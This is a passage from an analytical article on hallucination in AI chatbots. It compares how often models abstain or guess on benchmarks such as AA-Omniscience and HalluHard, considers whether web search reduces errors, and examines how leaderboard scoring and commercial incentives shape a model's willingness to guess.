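Missing facts alone do not easily explain these results. Jackson and colleagues also found that, among models with published weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate at a lower rate. This suggests that a model's knowledge and its willingness to guess depend on different things.

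The incentive explanation predicts this, but companies disclose too little about their training to show that rewards were the cause. Google could have produced Carbon's results by penalising errors, or by fine-tuning on example answers that match the model's knowledge, as Becker and colleagues did.

Carbon may also be better at recognising its own errors. It gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to roughly 37% of the questions. If it would have got a quarter of these right by guessing, it lost about 14% of its possible correct answers and avoided about 86% of its possible errors. The bell-curve calculation used earlier gives an AUROC of about 0.94 for this, well above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in most studies. Even if it would have got 40% of them right, the AUROC would be about 0.9.

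This estimate relies on an assumed guessing rate, and a test that mixes easy and very hard subjects makes errors easier to predict. Testers could measure that rate by instructing Carbon to guess every time, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. If the estimate holds up, abstaining on short factual questions already doesn't have to mean giving up a large share of correct answers.

### Does search remove the problem?

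AA-Omniscience tests memory with single questions, but people often use chatbots that can search the web, and they ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (2026) covers both with 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. In a conversation, an early mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so it can lead to more mistakes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the HalluHard benchmark appeared in February 2026, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Search thus prevented up to half of the hallucinations, which supports the view that missing facts contribute to hallucination. These percentages are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, because HalluHard uses open-ended tasks designed to be hard and counts hallucinations differently.

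A claim fails HalluHard's check if its reference is faulty or its content lacks grounding, so a claim that cites a real source can still fail. Search can replace an extrinsic hallucination with an intrinsic one, in which the model misstates a document it found.

Şenol and colleagues found that models can be very good at noticing when a document lacks an answer, but their test supplied the right document. A model that searches must recognise that it needs to look and then find the document itself. Jackson and colleagues point out that poorly calibrated models may search unnecessarily and may also fail to search when they should. They add that background knowledge helps a model search well, for example by helping it interpret an acronym. Search therefore removes part of the problem and shifts another part from recalling facts to judging when to search and what a source supports.

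Fact-checkers have found milder faults in chatbots' answers to everyday questions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks for its 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff then assessed repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

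Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. This suggests developers have made progress on well-known imitative falsehoods, at least in this small sample. The chatbots more often presented outdated information as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. They also attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and in a few cases gave inconsistent answers.

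Neither explanation fits these faults well. An outdated benefit rate was once true, so a filter for false statements would have kept the page it came from. A penalty for errors would discourage a model from repeating the old rate only if the grader had the current one. A missing caveat is even harder to penalise, because a grader that checks only for an expected answer may mark the response as correct.

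### Have leaderboards begun to penalise errors?

In 2025, Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, rewarded guessing in the same way as the leaderboards Kalai and colleagues surveyed. In November of that year, its ten tests included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but not AA-Omniscience.

The index now penalises errors directly. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total score. Another 5% comes from how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it fails to give the correct one.

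The 5% weight on hallucination rate was enough to affect first place. Carbon entered the index with 59 points, one more than Opus 5.5. Its lower hallucination rate gained it about two points relative to Opus, while its lower accuracy on the same test lost it about 0.7. If the test's whole 15% weight had gone to accuracy, Opus would probably have stayed ahead.

The weights also mean that many guesses lower a model's expected score. If Carbon answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining, its index score would rise by about 0.09 points if those answers were correct and fall by about 0.12 if they were wrong. Answering therefore raises its expected score only when the answer has more than about a 58% chance of being correct.

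But this threshold depends on a model's other results, so the incentive is erratic. For a model with Fable 5.1's results, turning an abstention into a correct answer adds 0.10 points through accuracy but subtracts about 0.11 through the hallucination rate, because the same errors become a larger share of the questions not answered correctly. Such a model therefore gains nothing by answering a question it is certain about. The net score avoids this problem because its penalty is fixed.

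Most of the index still gives no reward for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how all nine tests are scored, shows that a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam counts only correct answers. That test has a weight of 10%, twice that of the hallucination component. Several other tests cover programming or scientific work, where a task passes only if the result satisfies a set of checks.

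The company has also added penalties outside this index. In Harvey LAB-AA, its version of a legal work test, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages a model from adding invented details to good work, but it does not favour abstaining over guessing, since a model that declines the task presumably also gets no credit. Another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Decision Index, includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline.

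Adoption by other organisations is harder to judge. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, includes AA-Omniscience in its section on factuality. Anthropic has published net scores for its models, but that doesn't show that it uses those scores to train or select models.

### Do users and costs favour confident answers?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, doubts that better scoring would be enough. Xing argues that companies have commercial reasons to let their chatbots guess, because users prefer confident answers and estimating uncertainty takes more computing. If Xing is right, changing leaderboards would not remove the strongest incentive to guess.

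The computing argument applies to methods that compare several answers to each question, such as the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested. It applies much less to a model that has learned to abstain while generating only one answer. GPT-6 Astra had about half the hallucination rate of GPT-5.6 Sol and used about 10% fewer output tokens on the Intelligence Index. It cost more only because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token.

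A company can also charge an ordinary price for a leading model that abstains often. At standard prices, Carbon costs $7.76 per task on the index, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5 and $6.25 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures cover long programming and research tasks as well as factual questions, so they do not isolate the cost of abstaining.

Users' preferences are less clear. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, reports that Google sells Carbon to consumers through subscriptions of about $100 or $200 a month, and to developers at a lower price than Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Google evidently thinks it can sell its best model even though the model often abstains. But people who pay that much may care more about reliability than the general public does, and a launch does not show whether customers will stay.

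Carbon may also abstain less often in ordinary use than on AA-Omniscience, where the prompt tells it that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, because few users include such an instruction. The rise in hallucination rates from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would fit Xing's view, but a change in training unrelated to customers' wishes could also have caused it. A company could test the objection by giving similar groups of users two versions of a chatbot that differ only in how often they abstain, then comparing how many users in each group keep using it, including after they discover an error.
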